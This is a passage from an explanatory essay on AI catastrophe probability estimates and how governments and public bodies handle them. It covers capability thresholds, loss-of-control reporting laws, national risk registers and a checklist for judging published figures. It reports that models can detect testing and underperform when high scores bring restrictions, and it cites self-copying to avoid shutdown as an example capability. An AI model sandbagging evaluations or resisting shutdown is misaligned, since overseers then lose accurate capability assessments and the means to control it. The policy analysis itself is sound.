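A government can also leave P(doom) out and decide in advance how to respond when an AI shows a particular ability. For example, it could bar a developer from releasing a model if tests find that the model can copy itself and avoid shutdown. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of more capable models (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Such rules suit people who share Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to forecasts of extinction, because an official can point to a test result instead of someone's belief. They also have some support on both sides of the dispute, since dangerous abilities were among the best cruxes in the 2023 project.

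*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) makes a similar recommendation. It finds only weak evidence for most of the components of a loss of control, but advises policymakers to treat this as "a monitoring baseline, not a risk ceiling". It asks only whether the uncertainty is large enough to justify continued attention. The break-even formula supports asking that question, because monitoring costs little and so is worth doing even at a low probability.

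Some lawmakers have also imposed duties that don't depend on an agreed probability. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), California's Senate Bill 53 makes developers report loss-of-control incidents, and the EU's code of practice requires companies to assess and reduce the risk. A bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go further and have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely such scenarios are.

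It is difficult to choose which ability should trigger a response. Bengio and colleagues say it remains hard to judge when a model is likely enough to undermine human control to justify mandatory precautions. That judgment depends on a probability, so people who disagree about the probability of catastrophe will also disagree about where to set the threshold. Someone who puts it at 20% will want to act on early signs, while someone who puts it at 0.1% will want to see real damage first.

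The tests may also miss dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and that in some experiments models scored lower on tests of ability after being given information that a high score would lead to restrictions. A model may therefore pass because it is harmless or because its score understates its ability. An official who relies on thresholds needs an estimate of how often the tests miss dangerous abilities, and that estimate will again come largely from expert judgment.

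All three approaches require some judgment about the probability. This hardly matters for measures that require little sacrifice, which an official can adopt on robustness alone. But to justify a large sacrifice, such as a pause, she will have to say roughly how likely she thinks a catastrophe is and defend that estimate.

### How public bodies handle the numbers

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires an assessment of the risks from AI, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, pandemics and severe climate change. In RAND's assessment for the Department of Homeland Security, Willis and colleagues estimate that a supervolcano erupts about once in 15,000 years and a three-kilometer asteroid hits about once in 10 million years. They report other people's estimates for nuclear war this century, which range from negligible to over 80%.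 They give no figure for AI and call the likelihood "deeply uncertain".

They explain that the evidence is too thin for reliable estimates, and that even a structured survey of experts would probably not be enough for a risk this new. They also think that ranking such different hazards by probability would hide more than it revealed. They describe how each catastrophe could unfold, which shows which steps are supported by evidence and where someone could intervene. They warn that low confidence in an estimate doesn't mean the probability is low.

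This is a sensible way to describe the dangers, but Congress still has to divide money between asteroids and AI. Willis and colleagues recommend making plans where the evidence is adequate, paying for research where it isn't, and keeping plans flexible where research won't resolve the uncertainty. For AI, that mostly means research, which is a reasonable first step only if there is time to do it.

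The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* assesses how likely the country's most serious risks are and how much harm they would do. In an earlier edition, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security compared to that of chemical weapons*, officials sorted 89 risks into probability bands from under 0.2% to over 25%, looking two years ahead for malicious acts and five years ahead for other risks. The Cabinet Office bases each entry on a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which it says is not a prediction.

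In February 2026 the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister Dan Jarvis did not promise this in his answer (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He said that the UK government treats AI as a chronic risk and covers it in its *Chronic risks analysis*, a separate assessment of 26 medium- and long-term challenges. The register's July 2026 update added seven risks, including several cyber threats and interference in elections and other democratic processes. Defence Online (2026) reports that AI is making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common.

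A five-year horizon suits floods better than AI. The expert panel's median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 is 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Only the first would fall in the lowest band, so officials would have to choose a scenario before they could choose a band. A danger that mostly lies in the 2040s would also look negligible in every edition until then, even if officials needed to start preparing much earlier.

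The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a summit in 2023, draws on more than 100 experts and on advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations. Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on loss of control "varies greatly" and give no overall probability. Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan were both senior advisers and Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers, so it is hard to see what number they could all have accepted. The report breaks the danger into what AI systems can do, whether they tend to use those abilities harmfully, and whether people deploy them where they can do damage. This resembles Joseph Carlsmith's list of premises, but the report gives evidence instead of percentages.

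Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave them too late to act. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called the probability of losing control "particularly contested" and warned that if AI progress is very fast, the risk might become clear only when it is too late to prepare. The 2026 edition uses forecasts and scenarios more, including some from the Forecasting Research Institute, but still makes no policy recommendations.

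An annual report also goes out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May, METR had found that AI could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person 3.1 hours.

### A checklist for published figures

- What has to happen, and by when? Extinction, a tenth of humanity dying and a permanent loss of control are different events, and "within the next decade" is not "by 2100".
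- What did the question tell people to assume? Many figures apply only if AI progress is rapid, if AGI arrives, or if companies carry on unimpeded.
- Who answered, and who chose them? An estimate from people picked for being worried or skeptical mostly tells you how the organizers picked them.
- How small an answer could people easily give, and which other numbers had they just seen?
- Does the figure report people's own beliefs or their predictions of what others will say?
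- Is it one person's opinion, a median or a mean, and how far apart were the individual answers?
- How sure were they? Beard and colleagues recommend the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses separate terms for how likely something is and how confident its authors are in saying so.
- Would the decision be the same if the true figure were ten times higher or ten times lower? If not, get a second estimate in another format before acting on the first.
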